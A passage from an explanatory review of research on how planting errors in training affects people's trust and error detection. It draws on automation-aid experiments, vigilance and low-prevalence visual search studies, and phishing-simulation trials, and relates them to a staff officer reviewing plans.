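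A slow recovery like this doesn't prove that people overreact to failures. Suppose an ideal learner expects the aid to be wrong in a share e of cases and then sees one error. She needs (1 − e)/e correct cases to return to her original expectation. That is 19 cases if she expected 5 per cent errors, which is close to what the students needed, and 99 if she expected 1 per cent. Failures of a reliable aid are more surprising than its successes, so they ought to change her mind more. The students' estimates of the aid's reliability might show whether they reacted more strongly than an ideal learner would. The researchers collected such estimates, but neither paper reports them.

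In the four-block groups, students who had met an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent among students who had not. The difference persisted for the whole session, even as trust recovered. An instructor who relied on a trust questionnaire might therefore conclude that the effect of a planted error had worn off when the trainee was still checking almost everything.

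There was much less evidence of the positive loop in the students' behavior. Neither group checked noticeably less as the blocks went by, and students made no more commission errors after twenty correct diagnoses than after five. Two hours may be too short, since Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months or years in real control rooms. In the experiment with 45 participants, who were tested a week after training, the differences in trust that training had created disappeared during the test session.

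### Opening a reading without taking it in

More checking helps only if people absorb what they see, and in Manzey and colleagues' other experiment they often didn't. Of the 56 students, 14 diagnosed every fault by hand and 42 used one of three versions of the aid. All 42 had been warned that the aid was not perfect, but none had seen it fail. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a false one. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted it, while 13 of the 14 working by hand identified the same fault correctly.

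Eleven of the eighteen students who accepted the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had on earlier, correct diagnoses.

In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation immediately after the final decision and asked the students what they had seen. Of the eleven who followed the false diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them but could not correctly recall what they showed. The nitrogen flow was much too low, but three of these four remembered it as normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis. Only one student knew the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason. Among the 77 students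 who rejected the false diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

A typical diagnosis needed two to four verification steps, so the difference between 97.4 and 92.0 per cent amounts to one extra step in every five to nine diagnoses. That is very little extra checking for such a large fall in commission errors. The early failure may also have made students read the data more attentively, though nobody compared the two groups' attention directly.

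It also limits what an instructor can infer from a log of opened files. Months after the course, the officer may still open the source tables behind every plan. But if she has not seen a wrong figure for weeks, she may be looking at them much as the eleven students looked at their readings.

### Did anyone measure needless checking?

The Berlin researchers scored students against the checks needed for complete verification. A student who opened every necessary reading scored 100 per cent, and opening more did not raise the score. This measure suits a study of complacency, but it cannot detect excessive checking. The experimenters also told students to cross-check the aid's diagnoses, so by the rules of the task no verification was needless, however reliable the aid.

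Only the 2008 experiment on misses used a checking measure without a ceiling. While the aid was silent, students who had met missed faults opened about a third more readings than those who had received a warning, an extra 4.6 clicks a minute. Bahner and colleagues interpret the extra checking as less complacency, which is reasonable when the aid is about to miss two faults in 14. If the aid missed only one in a thousand, most of those clicks would be wasted. The extra checking might have delayed carbon dioxide records or slowed reactions to the icon, but the paper gives no results for either task.

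Reichenbach and colleagues measured how long students took to accept or reject a diagnosis, and found no significant difference between those with and without an early failure. This fits with the small number of extra steps the first group took, and it is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who worries that planted errors slow people down. But each step in this task took a click, and an officer who opened one more source table in every five plans might notice the delay.

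Manzey and colleagues came closest to identifying needless checks in the experiment with 56 students. They separated the readings necessary to verify a diagnosis from a wider set that was relevant but not essential. Over three blocks of correct advice, students opened fewer of the relevant readings overall, but their use of the necessary ones held steady at 93.5 per cent, so the checks they dropped were optional. If planted errors produced indiscriminate suspicion, optional checks should increase, or decline more slowly. But none of these students had met a planted error, and in the experiment on early failures the researchers counted only necessary readings.

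The results also do not show whether the trained students had become more skilled or just more suspicious. In the 56-student experiment, those with an aid got close to 100 per cent of diagnoses right while the aid was reliable, so they can hardly have overruled any good advice. No equivalent figure is reported for the experiments that compared people with and without experience of failure.

### Why the training rate could hardly mislead anyone

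In the misses experiment, the aid failed on two of ten faults in training (20 per cent) and three of fourteen in the test (21 per cent). A student who expected the same failure rate in the test would have been almost exactly right, so there was hardly any room for base-rate distortion. The extra checking that Bahner and colleagues observed was therefore a sensible response to the aid's actual failure rate.

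The match was not perfect from the student's point of view, since all three failures came after nine faults that the aid handled correctly. The students with experience of misses still checked more than the others throughout, but nine correct cases are too few to overturn what the training had taught. An ideal learner with no opinion at the start would finish the training expecting a failure rate of 25 per cent, and after nine correct cases would still expect 14 per cent. The result does not show whether the extra checking would persist after nine hundred correct cases.

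AutoCAMS produced 14 faults in 100 minutes. If its aid were wrong in 1 per cent of cases, an operator would need 299 cases to be nearly sure of meeting one error, which would take about 36 hours at that pace. A laboratory can't easily wait that long, which is probably why the researchers made their aid fail far more often than a useful product would.

The experiment with an early failure avoids the problem in another way. Its first false diagnosis came in the main session, from the same aid the students went on using, so they never moved from a course with one error rate to a job with another. The experiment also allows an unplanned comparison of rates. Before the final false diagnosis, some students had seen one failure in six cases and others one in 21. None of the 22 students in the higher-rate group followed the final false diagnosis, and two of the 22 in the lower-rate group did. A difference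 of two people is too small to interpret, and the lower-rate group had also gone longer since last seeing the aid fail.

The planted failures had another advantage that real courses may lack. The same simulation generated the failures in training and in the test, so trainees did not have to apply what they had learned from an instructor's invented mistake to a machine's real one. Under these good conditions, one or two failures with clear feedback made people much better at catching the next failure of the same kind. If so few are enough for that, instructors may not need to plant errors in one case out of five. But none of these experiments compared two failures with ten, or tested people at a 1 per cent failure rate after training them at 20 per cent.

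## Detection experiments: practising at one rate and working at another

Since the 1960s, psychologists have run experiments in which people practise at one target rate and are tested at another. Participants watched for faint signals or searched pictures of luggage for weapons, and the experimenters controlled how often a target appeared. These are the most direct laboratory tests of base-rate distortion, because the rate could change between practice and test while the task stayed the same. But the participants had no decision aid, so to apply the results to the staff officer we have to assume that people learn how often to expect a bad plan in much the same way as they learn how often to expect a signal or a weapon.

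### Practice at 18 per cent, work at 2 per cent

In 1964 the psychologists W. P. Colquhoun and A. D. Baddeley studied whether expectations formed in practice contribute to the vigilance decrement, the decline in detections as someone watches for rare signals over a long session. Some participants practised with signals in 18 per cent of events and others with signals in 2 per cent. The researchers then split each group again for the test, which gave four combinations of practice and test rates.

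| | Test at 18% | Test at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| **Practice at 18%** | Expectation fits | Expects too many signals |
| **Practice at 2%** | Expects too few signals | Expectation fits |

People who practised at the high rate detected more signals in the test. Detections fell most steeply over the session among people who moved from 18 per cent in practice to 2 per cent in the test, the combination closest to the officer's move from the course to headquarters. The two psychologists followed up the experiment in *Influence of signal probability during pretraining on vigilance decrement* (1967).

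Both groups tested at 2 per cent did the same job for the same length of time, so if tiredness alone caused the decline, the practice rate should have made no difference. Part of the steep decline was therefore probably due to a false expectation wearing off.

The extra detections could reflect either skill or suspicion. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, gave five separate groups a 40-minute visual task with signals at rates of 2, 6, 18, 24 and 36 per cent. Groups shown more signals detected a larger share of them but also reported more signals that weren't there. The analysis suggested that the rate had changed how readily people reported a signal (the criterion) but not how well they could distinguish signals from non-signals (d′). The study varied the rate in the task itself, not in earlier practice, so it bears only indirectly on training. Even so,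 it makes a greater readiness to report signals the more likely explanation of the 1964 finding.

Signals in tasks like these are brief, and a watcher who looks away misses them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts these tasks with screening, where an expert studies an image that stays in view until he or she moves on. The officer's plans also stay on her desk, so experiments with pictures of luggage resemble her work more closely than these tasks do.

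### Why people miss rare weapons

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to find objects against a noisy background, a rough imitation of baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

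But they made hardly any false alarms, so the extra misses could have come from a stricter criterion or from lower sensitivity, the ambiguity that Skinner and Giesbrecht describe. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) used a more complex task, in which participants looked for guns and knives in simulated X-rays of packed bags. They missed 20 per cent at 50 per cent prevalence and 46 per cent at 2 per cent prevalence. They also made enough false alarms for the researchers to separate the two explanations, and the main change was a stricter criterion.

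People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011), in *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, timed 15 people on a similar luggage task. Participants took an average of 2.7 seconds to declare a bag clear when 94 per cent of bags held a weapon, 1.5 seconds when 50 per cent did, and 1.2 seconds when 6 per cent did. Misses rose from 2 to 6 to 15 per cent as weapons became rarer. Wolfe and Van Wert had proposed in 2010 that prevalence sets two thresholds, one for how much evidence a suspicious item needs and one for when to give up the search. For the officer, these would be how odd a fuel figure must look before she objects and how many pages she reads before she signs.

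The shift in criterion is one of the better-established findings in this field. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons of low prevalence with prevalence near 50 per cent, drawn from 29 publications. The average shift in criterion was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because the smallest studies tended to report the biggest effects, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2 and 5 per cent. Very few were below 1 per cent, so there is little evidence from the range where a good decision aid would operate.

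In some misses, people see the target but have already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let participants correct their last answer, and many did. This kind of error probably matters less for someone who has to sign a document than for someone who presses a key every second or two.

### Students who trained on too many weapons

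Wolfe's early experiments compared people working at different target rates. An instructor needs to know what happens when people train at different rates and then all work at the same one, which Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013) tested in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*. Their students searched X-ray images of luggage for sharp glass objects and metal tools. Each image stayed on screen for four seconds, and the students clicked if they saw a target. In the first study, 36 students trained on 400 bags, with feedback after each. A third trained with a target in every bag, a third with a target in half the bags, and a third with a target in one bag in five. All then searched 100 more bags, 20 of which held a target. Nobody told them any of the rates.

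The final test in that study used the targets from training. A second study tested students on targets they had never seen. The table gives the share of harmless bags in which the students reported a target during the final test.

| Bags with a target in training | Familiar targets in the test | New targets in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 42% |
| 50% | 4% | 19% |
| 20% | 2% | 2% |

With familiar targets, false alarms rose as base-rate distortion predicts, but the differences were too small to be reliable with twelve students per group. With new targets, the differences were very large. The students who had trained at 100 per cent had never seen a harmless bag, so they had never had a chance to raise a false alarm and learn from it. No sensible course would leave out harmless bags, so the 50 per cent group is a fairer comparison with the officer. That group was raising false alarms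 on about 2 per cent of harmless bags by the end of training and averaged 19 per cent in the test, though its members varied widely.

A misplaced criterion does more damage when sensitivity is low, as in the earlier calculation. This may explain why unfamiliar targets made such a difference. The officer will be in a similar position if the planner's real mistakes look different from the ones her instructors invented, and a high injection rate may then do the most harm.

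In the first two studies, students who trained at 100 per cent saw five times as many targets as those who trained at 20 per cent, so either the number of targets or their share of the bags could have caused the differences. In a third study, Madhavan and colleagues showed everyone 100 targets and again tested them on new ones. The training rate no longer affected how many targets the students caught, but those who had trained at 100 per cent still raised more false alarms. The extra examples may explain why the 100 per cent group also caught more targets in the second study.

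If this is right, instructors could add good plans to a course while keeping the same number of bad ones, which would lower the injection rate without removing any examples of failure. The course would be longer, but its graduates might object to fewer sound plans and still catch as many bad ones. This inference rests on comparing separate studies of students looking at luggage, so such a course is worth trying but might not work.

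### Ten bursts of retraining

In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare weapons, and most failed. The one that worked made weapons more common for short periods. Participants first practised on 300 bags, half of which held a weapon. They then searched 1,000 bags, 2 per cent of which held a weapon, without feedback on their answers. Ten bursts of 40 bags interrupted this search. In each burst, half the bags held a weapon and participants got feedback after every answer.

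The bursts made people report weapons more readily, and they missed fewer in the low-prevalence work in between. Caruso and colleagues explain that participants got feedback only during the bursts, so they used the bursts to judge how common weapons were overall. The remedy was therefore to distort the base rate deliberately. It also led to more false alarms on harmless bags, as one would expect when the criterion shifts but sensitivity doesn't.

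The ten bursts contained 200 planted weapons, while the other 1,000 bags, at 2 per cent, contained 20. The bursts also added 400 bags, or 40 per cent more work. That is tolerable when a bag takes two seconds, but an officer who reviews ten plans a day would spend four days on each burst. With one burst for every hundred plans, the officer would do four days of drill after every ten days of work. Airports instead scatter single planted targets among the real bags, which takes far less time but gives screeners no concentrated practice.

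False feedback can have a similar effect without interrupting the work. Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search*, falsely told some participants that they had missed targets. These participants then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues describe a later mammogram task in which exaggerated reports of misses led people to report too many cancers. A manager who did this to real staff would be lying to them about their work, whereas a manager who plants errors can truthfully tell staff when they miss one. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, also doubt that false feedback would keep working once people knew it was unreliable.

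### Telling people the true rate

Lau and Huang's 2010 findings suggest that the simplest correction, telling trainees at the end of the course that the planner is really wrong about once in a hundred plans, may not work. Their conclusion is the paper's title: *The prevalence effect is determined by past experience, not future prospects*.

Ishibashi and colleagues describe four experiments by Lau and Huang. In two, Lau and Huang told participants that one background colour meant a 50 per cent chance of a target and another meant 10 per cent. This was true in some blocks, but in others the real rate stayed constant whatever the colour. The colour affected how long people searched before answering "absent", but how often they missed targets depended on the real rate. In the other two experiments, the colours always indicated the real odds. The miss rate still depended on how common targets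 had been overall, and knowing the odds for the next image did not change it.

Ishibashi and colleagues then tested a wider range of rates, showing a symbol before each bag that reliably indicated the chance of a weapon. Participants learned from experience what the symbols meant. In the block where 20 per cent of bags held a weapon, one symbol meant a 50 per cent chance and the other 6 per cent. Participants' estimates averaged 46 and 13 per cent, so they broadly understood the symbols. They searched for longer when a weapon was more likely, but missed about the same proportion of weapons with both symbols. The only detectable effect on errors was a rise in false alarms from 1 to 2.4 per cent.

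People can evidently know a rate and still not act on it when they decide whether they have seen a target. Base-rate distortion may therefore not always be a false expectation. The officer might write "one in a hundred" on a questionnaire and still respond to each plan as if it came from the course.

But none of these experiments tested what an instructor would actually give people, which is one lasting statement about a new workplace. That is much easier to apply than colours and symbols that changed from one image to the next and had to be used within a second or two. Instructions given before a task do sometimes work. In an experiment Wolfe describes, every display held one or two targets, and the researchers told participants before a trial to expect either "one or two" or "up to two". People who heard "up to two" made more errors because they thought some displays might be empty. *Self-Generated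 Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes in its summary of the research that expectations from instructions affect search differently from expectations that people form themselves.

An instructor should still state the true rate, but it would be unwise to expect one sentence to undo a week of practice.

### How long a trained criterion lasts

Experience at the new rate should eventually correct expectations formed at the old one. Wolfe and Van Wert measured how fast this happens by gradually lowering prevalence from 100 per cent to zero over 500 trials, then raising it again over the next 500. Participants' criterion followed the change with a delay. Wolfe and Van Wert used this delay to estimate that people judge prevalence from about the last four dozen trials. Ishibashi and colleagues found that the last ten trials have only a weak influence, which fits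 with people averaging over several dozen.

If the same figure applied to plans, the officer would lose her course criterion in about a week. The ideal learner took much longer, needing 173 plans to get her estimate below 5 per cent, because she gave the course as much weight as anything she saw later. But forgetting so quickly could take the officer from expecting too many errors to expecting too few, with little time at the right level, because someone who remembers only her last 48 plans will often remember no bad ones.

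Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found a much more durable effect. People using a phone app judged whether pictures of skin showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 pictures, of which 20 or 50 per cent showed melanomas, and participants got feedback either after every answer or not at all. The participants, mostly medical or pre-medical students, could do several blocks over six days. Wolfe analysed 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks.

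People were readier to answer "melanoma" after a 50 per cent block with feedback and more reluctant after a 20 per cent one, whatever the rate in the next block. Their ability to tell melanomas from non-melanomas hardly changed. The effects were small to moderate, but they did not weaken with the delay between blocks, even when people came back a day or more later. They were also as large in the last 40 pictures of the second block as in the first 40, although by then an average over the last four dozen trials should have consisted mostly of new cases. Wolfe compares the effect to education, where a fact does not disappear from memory within hours of a lesson.

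No one has reconciled the two results. The gradual changes in prevalence may have taught people to keep updating, or people may make a quick adjustment alongside a smaller, more lasting one. Wolfe notes that the influence must fade at some point. He also asks whether the effect would survive a move from something people recognise as a course to real work, which is the most important question for training. His participants only started another block of the same task.

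Similarity between the course and the job may matter a great deal. Earlier researchers had people alternate between two searches and found that how often targets appeared in one affected behaviour in the other only if the items looked alike. In *Failure of Transferring Target-Prevalence Effect Driven by Visual Dissimilarity of Search Items*, Son, Park and Hyun changed only features irrelevant to the search, and the effect still failed to transfer. An officer who trains on the same planner and screens she will use at headquarters is therefore more likely to carry the course's criterion into the job than one who trains on paper exercises. Realistic training could make the distortion worse, even though instructors would want realism for every other reason.

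Whether a rate has a lasting effect seems to depend on feedback. In Wolfe's data, blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block. Lyu and colleagues found that feedback can even reverse the way people's judgments shift when the rate changes. They showed people dots on a scale from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end for the first 200 trials, and only a tenth did for the next 400. With feedback, people became stricter about what they called blue, as the prevalence effect predicts. Without it, they began to call dots blue that they had previously called purple.

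Lyu and colleagues suggest that people respond to whatever information they have. When targets are rare and people get feedback, most of the mistakes they hear about are false alarms, so they try to make fewer of them. Without feedback, they notice only that they keep answering "not blue", suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate. Participants who did the version with feedback first kept their strict standard when the feedback stopped. In a repeat with rounded and bumpy shapes, participants who had feedback first showed no drift towards leniency in the 600 trials after it stopped.

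So the officer's criterion may depend on what she hears after leaving the course. If nobody tells her whether the plans she signed were right, she could keep the course's standard for a long time, or look harder for faults because she finds so few. In practice, she would probably hear mostly about her false alarms, because the planning staff will soon tell her when she sends back a sound plan, while a bad plan that causes no trouble may never come to light. That feedback would make her demand stronger evidence before calling something an error, and she would miss more real ones.

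### A wandering mind

Changing people's expectations might do little good if they miss rare targets for another reason. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 10 or 50 per cent of 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. Participants received no feedback, so they could not blame a wandering mind for an answer they knew was wrong.

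People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering on the displays that contained a target. Statistical models that included mind wandering predicted the misses well, and adding prevalence improved the predictions little or not at all. Even so, Dewis and colleagues think low prevalence most likely causes misses partly through mind wandering and partly in other ways.

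There are good reasons for that caution. Distracted searchers should make more errors of every kind, and these participants did raise more false alarms when their minds had wandered. But low prevalence usually produces more misses and fewer false alarms, and sensitivity did not reliably fall across the 29 publications that Caruso and colleagues reviewed. Reaction times also fit the theory poorly. Participants took slightly longer to declare a display empty when their minds had wandered, while low prevalence made them quicker. Finally, the experiment gave no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion is considerably smaller without it, so Dewis and colleagues may have measured the prevalence effect under conditions where the criterion shift contributes least to it.

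Mind wandering could still be a large part of the problem in a job where feedback is rare and most cases are dull. If so, planted errors would help mainly by giving people something to find at work, and an intensive course beforehand would do little to keep them alert months later. A shorter shift might help as much as either. On the criterion account, by contrast, the rate people experience in training has a lasting effect, which could be good or bad.

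### The same criterion as a fault and as a remedy

Wolfe's group and Madhavan's group both shifted people's criterion toward reporting a weapon, but they judged the result differently. Wolfe and colleagues wanted people to miss fewer weapons, so they saw the criterion carried over from high-rate practice as a solution. Madhavan and colleagues counted the shift as a drawback because they wanted to balance detections against false alarms and search time.

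The miss rates in the 2007 experiments can be used to estimate roughly when each view is right. Suppose a searcher with the low-prevalence criterion misses 46 per cent of weapons and raises false alarms on 3 per cent of harmless bags (the 3 per cent is illustrative). If she adopts the criterion that gives a 20 per cent miss rate and her sensitivity stays the same, her false alarms rise to about 13 per cent. In 1,000 bags with 20 weapons, she catches about five more weapons and searches about 95 more harmless bags, or about 18 for each extra weapon.

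She should bring that criterion to work only if a missed weapon does more harm than eighteen needless searches. In that case, the false expectation from her training improves her decisions. Otherwise, it is a distortion that someone should correct. With targets in 1 per cent of cases, like the officer's bad plans, each extra catch would come with about 37 needless objections. An instructor might accept that many when planning convoys over weak bridges, but would not when planning office deliveries.

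## Phishing training and simulated attacks

A phishing email poses as a message from a trusted sender to steal a password or install harmful software. Like weapons in luggage, phishing emails are rare among harmless items. But judging an email is closer to the officer's work than screening luggage is, because it takes reading and some knowledge of what a normal message looks like. Laboratory researchers have directly varied the share of phishing emails in training. Companies and hospitals have sent employees a few unannounced fakes and counted how many clicked.

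### Training at 25, 50 or 75 per cent

Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained people on sets of emails that were 25, 50 or 75 per cent phishing, then tested them on new emails that were 20 per cent phishing. The 298 participants, recruited online, judged ten emails before training, forty during it and ten afterwards. During training, but not before or after it, they learned whether their answers were right. *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?* (Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez, 2024) compared these participants with about 300 others who did the same task but lost a point for each wrong answer.

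| Phishing emails in training | Phishing caught afterwards | Legitimate emails called phishing | Criterion after training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | least | fewest | slightly stricter | lower |
| 50% | more | more | more lenient | higher |
| 75% | most | most | most lenient | higher |

The training rate had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The statistics in the 2024 paper imply that it explained about 14 per cent of the variation in how much people's criterion changed, but less than half a per cent of the variation in how much their sensitivity changed. They also imply that the criteria of the 25 and 75 per cent groups differed by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. So people who trained on more phishing emails became more suspicious, but not noticeably better at telling phishing from legitimate emails.

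Each ten-email test contained only two phishing emails, so a participant's hit rate could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Even with almost 600 people, the experiments could easily have missed a small gain in skill, such as a difference of 0.3 in d′ between two groups.

The 75 per cent rate was best for catching phishing, and the 25 per cent rate was best for leaving legitimate emails alone. The scoring treated both kinds of mistake alike, which favours the criterion of someone who expects few phishing emails. Deducting a point for every mistake made no significant difference. Signal detection theory would predict this, because the deduction applied equally to misses and false alarms, so their relative weight, and therefore the best criterion, stayed the same. A trainer who wanted to use points to make trainees less suspicious would have to deduct more for a false alarm than for a miss.

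Even the lowest training rate was above the test rate, so no group trained at the true rate, and the experiment compares only degrees of exaggeration. In odds terms, training at 25 per cent overstated the frequency of phishing in the test by a third, and training at 75 per cent overstated it twelvefold. The officer's course overstated the planner's errors about 25-fold.

The test rate was unrealistic. Cranford, Singh and colleagues point out in *Modeling Phishing Susceptibility as Decisions from Experience* that people see far more legitimate emails than phishing ones. Suppose training raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points. If 20 per cent of emails are phishing, people wrongly reject four more legitimate emails for each extra phishing email they catch. If 1 per cent are phishing, they wrongly reject 99 more.

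Cranford and colleagues also built a computer model that reproduced the participants' behaviour fairly well. It stores every email it is given, along with whether that email was phishing, and classifies a new one by its resemblance to those stored. A model that has stored more phishing emails is more likely to retrieve one, so it classifies more new emails as phishing. It has no separate estimate of the base rate to correct, and perhaps the officer doesn't either.

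The model fitted best when old memories did not fade and half of its starting memories were phishing emails. Starting it with mostly legitimate emails, as in a real inbox, made it classify too many emails as legitimate. One explanation Cranford and colleagues offer is that participants expected some phishing emails because they were in an experiment. If so, their suspicion was partly a response to being tested, which is also a problem in tests of pilots and radiologists.

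Trainers can improve people's skill without changing the injection rate. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, found that people became better at telling phishing from legitimate emails when they got detailed feedback than when they learned only whether they were right. The choice of examples probably matters too. In *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?*, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues sorted 186 phishing emails into groups with similar features. People caught 90 per cent of the emails in the group least like legitimate ones and 72 per cent in the group most like them. They were good at noticing offers, urgent language and requests for passwords, but worse at noticing when a sender's address didn't match the supposed sender. A course could focus its examples on the signs that people overlook.

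### A few fakes in a working inbox

Employers usually plant phishing emails far less often. In embedded training, an organisation sends staff a simulated phishing email, and anyone who falls for it sees a page explaining the mistake. For an employee who receives forty emails each working day, one simulation a month is about one email in 800. At that rate, simulations are unlikely to make phishing seem much more common than it is, but they also give employees little practice.

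The practice may even do harm. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun worked with a company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The study randomized the order of the emails and whether an employee who fell for one would see a training page. Reading the page was voluntary.

The half assigned to training clicked on 3,593 simulated emails, about 6.1 per cent of those they received, and the other half clicked on 3,087, about 5.2 per cent. The gap was wider for dangerous actions, such as entering a password or enabling macros in an attachment, which the training half took 2,730 times and the other half 2,155 times. These totals include everyone's first failure, which came before the training page could have had any effect. The difference appeared among people who fell for two or more emails, so the page probably had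 a larger effect on those who saw it than the totals suggest.

Lain and colleagues suggest that the training may have given employees a false sense of security. For example, employees might have mistaken the training page for a company tool that had just stopped a real attack. The officer could draw a similar lesson from a course in which signing a bad plan leads only to a talk with the instructor. If she comes to assume someone will stop a bad plan before the convoy leaves, the planted errors will have made her less careful.

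The same group's next study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), had a more favourable result. The researchers sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees and interviewed 25 of them. Embedded training improved later behaviour compared with a control group, but a message that only warned of consequences for failing again worked at least as well. Even the most susceptible employees felt the training material told them nothing new. Lain and colleagues conclude that the training helped by reminding employees about phishing, which they see as mainly a problem of attention. Delivering the material a day later was as effective as showing it immediately, and rewards for reporting phishing had no observable benefit.

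At a large hospital system in San Diego, Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees who received simulated emails over eight months. The hospital assigned them at random to four types of training or to a control group of nearly 4,000, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked. Training lowered the odds of failing by 9.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 13.7. Averaged over all ten emails, the failure rate was 12.0 per cent with training and 13.8 per cent without it. The difference between one email and another was far larger, as some examples show:

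| Subject of the simulated email | Failed without training | Failed with training (average of four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended email account | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

If a security manager sent the vacation email in January and the suspended-account email in June, failures would drop by more than 90% even if nobody had learned anything. To tell whether training made a difference, the manager needs a control group that receives the same emails.

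Most employees learned little because they received no training. In a typical round, about 10 per cent failed, and the other 90 per cent never found out they had been tested. Avoiding one simulated email did not mean that someone needed no training, since 56 per cent of all employees failed at least once in the eight months. Of those who did reach a training page, more than half left within ten seconds.

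Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of later failure than others in the interactive groups. They may have been more conscientious to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who completed a static page did no better than those who didn't. But completing the interactive lesson meant answering every question, while completing the static page meant scrolling down and clicking a button. The interactive lesson would have selected more strongly for conscientious people, so the comparison doesn't rule out conscientiousness as the full explanation.

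Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested a design more like the officer's course, with compulsory training followed by a surprise test at work. At an American financial technology firm, 6,023 employees watched lectures and took a quiz, another 6,026 did the same and also completed interactive exercises with sample phishing emails, and 462 had no training until the study ended. Within three months, each employee received one simulated phishing email. Training had no significant effect on clicking or reporting, but the click rate rose from 7 per cent for easy emails to 15 per cent for hard ones.

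This result is weaker evidence against training than the title suggests. With 462 people in the control group and about one in ten clicking, the margin of error on the comparison is nearly three percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a benefit as large as the 1.7 points in San Diego. The margin is only about one point for the comparison between the two kinds of training, so the exercises can't have added much to the lectures.

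These trials tested exposure to planted errors, but none varied how many fakes employees received, so they can't show whether one a month is better than one a week. Their effects were tiny compared with those in the Berlin experiments, where one or two failures of the aid greatly reduced later mistakes. One likely reason is that almost everyone with an email account already knows phishing exists, whereas the Berlin students had never seen their aid fail. The employees also mostly ignored the lesson and then faced a different trick weeks later.

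Whatever people learn seems to fade. *Phishing awareness and education*, by Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, describes an earlier study in which a training programme's benefit was still detectable after four months but not after six. In San Diego, employees who had recently completed the hospital's annual security course failed about as often as those who had taken it many months before. A reminder effect would have to be renewed, which favours occasional planted emails during work over a single intensive course.

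### Counting legitimate emails that people reject

Click rates in simulated attacks count only the fake phishing emails that people fall for, so a lower rate could mean better judgement, more suspicion of all email or that people aren't reading their email. It can also mean that the fakes were too easy, irrelevant to people's jobs or much like earlier ones. Canfield, who studied the problem with signal detection theory, says in *Gone phishin'* (2016) that training probably makes people more cautious but may not always make them better at telling phishing from legitimate email. She thinks encouraging caution may be more useful. That depends on how many legitimate emails cautious people reject.

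Employees can reject a legitimate email by ignoring it or by reporting it as phishing. False reports are easier to count, and security staff must spend time examining them. Ho and colleagues name false reports as a potential drawback of training, though they did not study reporting. Rozema and Davis did measure reporting, but they counted reports of simulated attacks, which are correct. An increase in these reports would look like success even if employees were also reporting legitimate emails.

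The first ETH Zurich trial, by Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, shows how an organisation could collect the missing figures. The company gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and participants used it 14,401 times. Of those reports, 11,035 concerned simulated emails, about 9 per cent of all those sent. The other 3,366 concerned ordinary incoming mail, which could be real attacks, spam or legitimate messages. An automatic filter and the company's IT staff sorted the reports, and the system could tell employees when they had reported a legitimate email. A company with such records could compare the share of legitimate emails that trained and untrained staff wrongly report.

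That trial also tested warnings placed above suspicious emails. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for a similar number who saw short warnings and 1,289 for those who saw detailed ones. The warnings reduced clicks by about two-thirds, far more than any training did. But they appeared only on simulated phishing emails, so they were always right. The trial couldn't measure how many legitimate emails people would reject if a real filter put the same warnings on them.

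Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that an early form of embedded training did not make people less willing to click on links in legitimate emails. In the 2019 experiment by Singh and colleagues, however, false alarms rose with the share of phishing in training. Injection rates might explain the difference, since embedded training plants few emails and the classification task planted many. But the studies also differed in their tasks and feedback, so this is only a plausible explanation.

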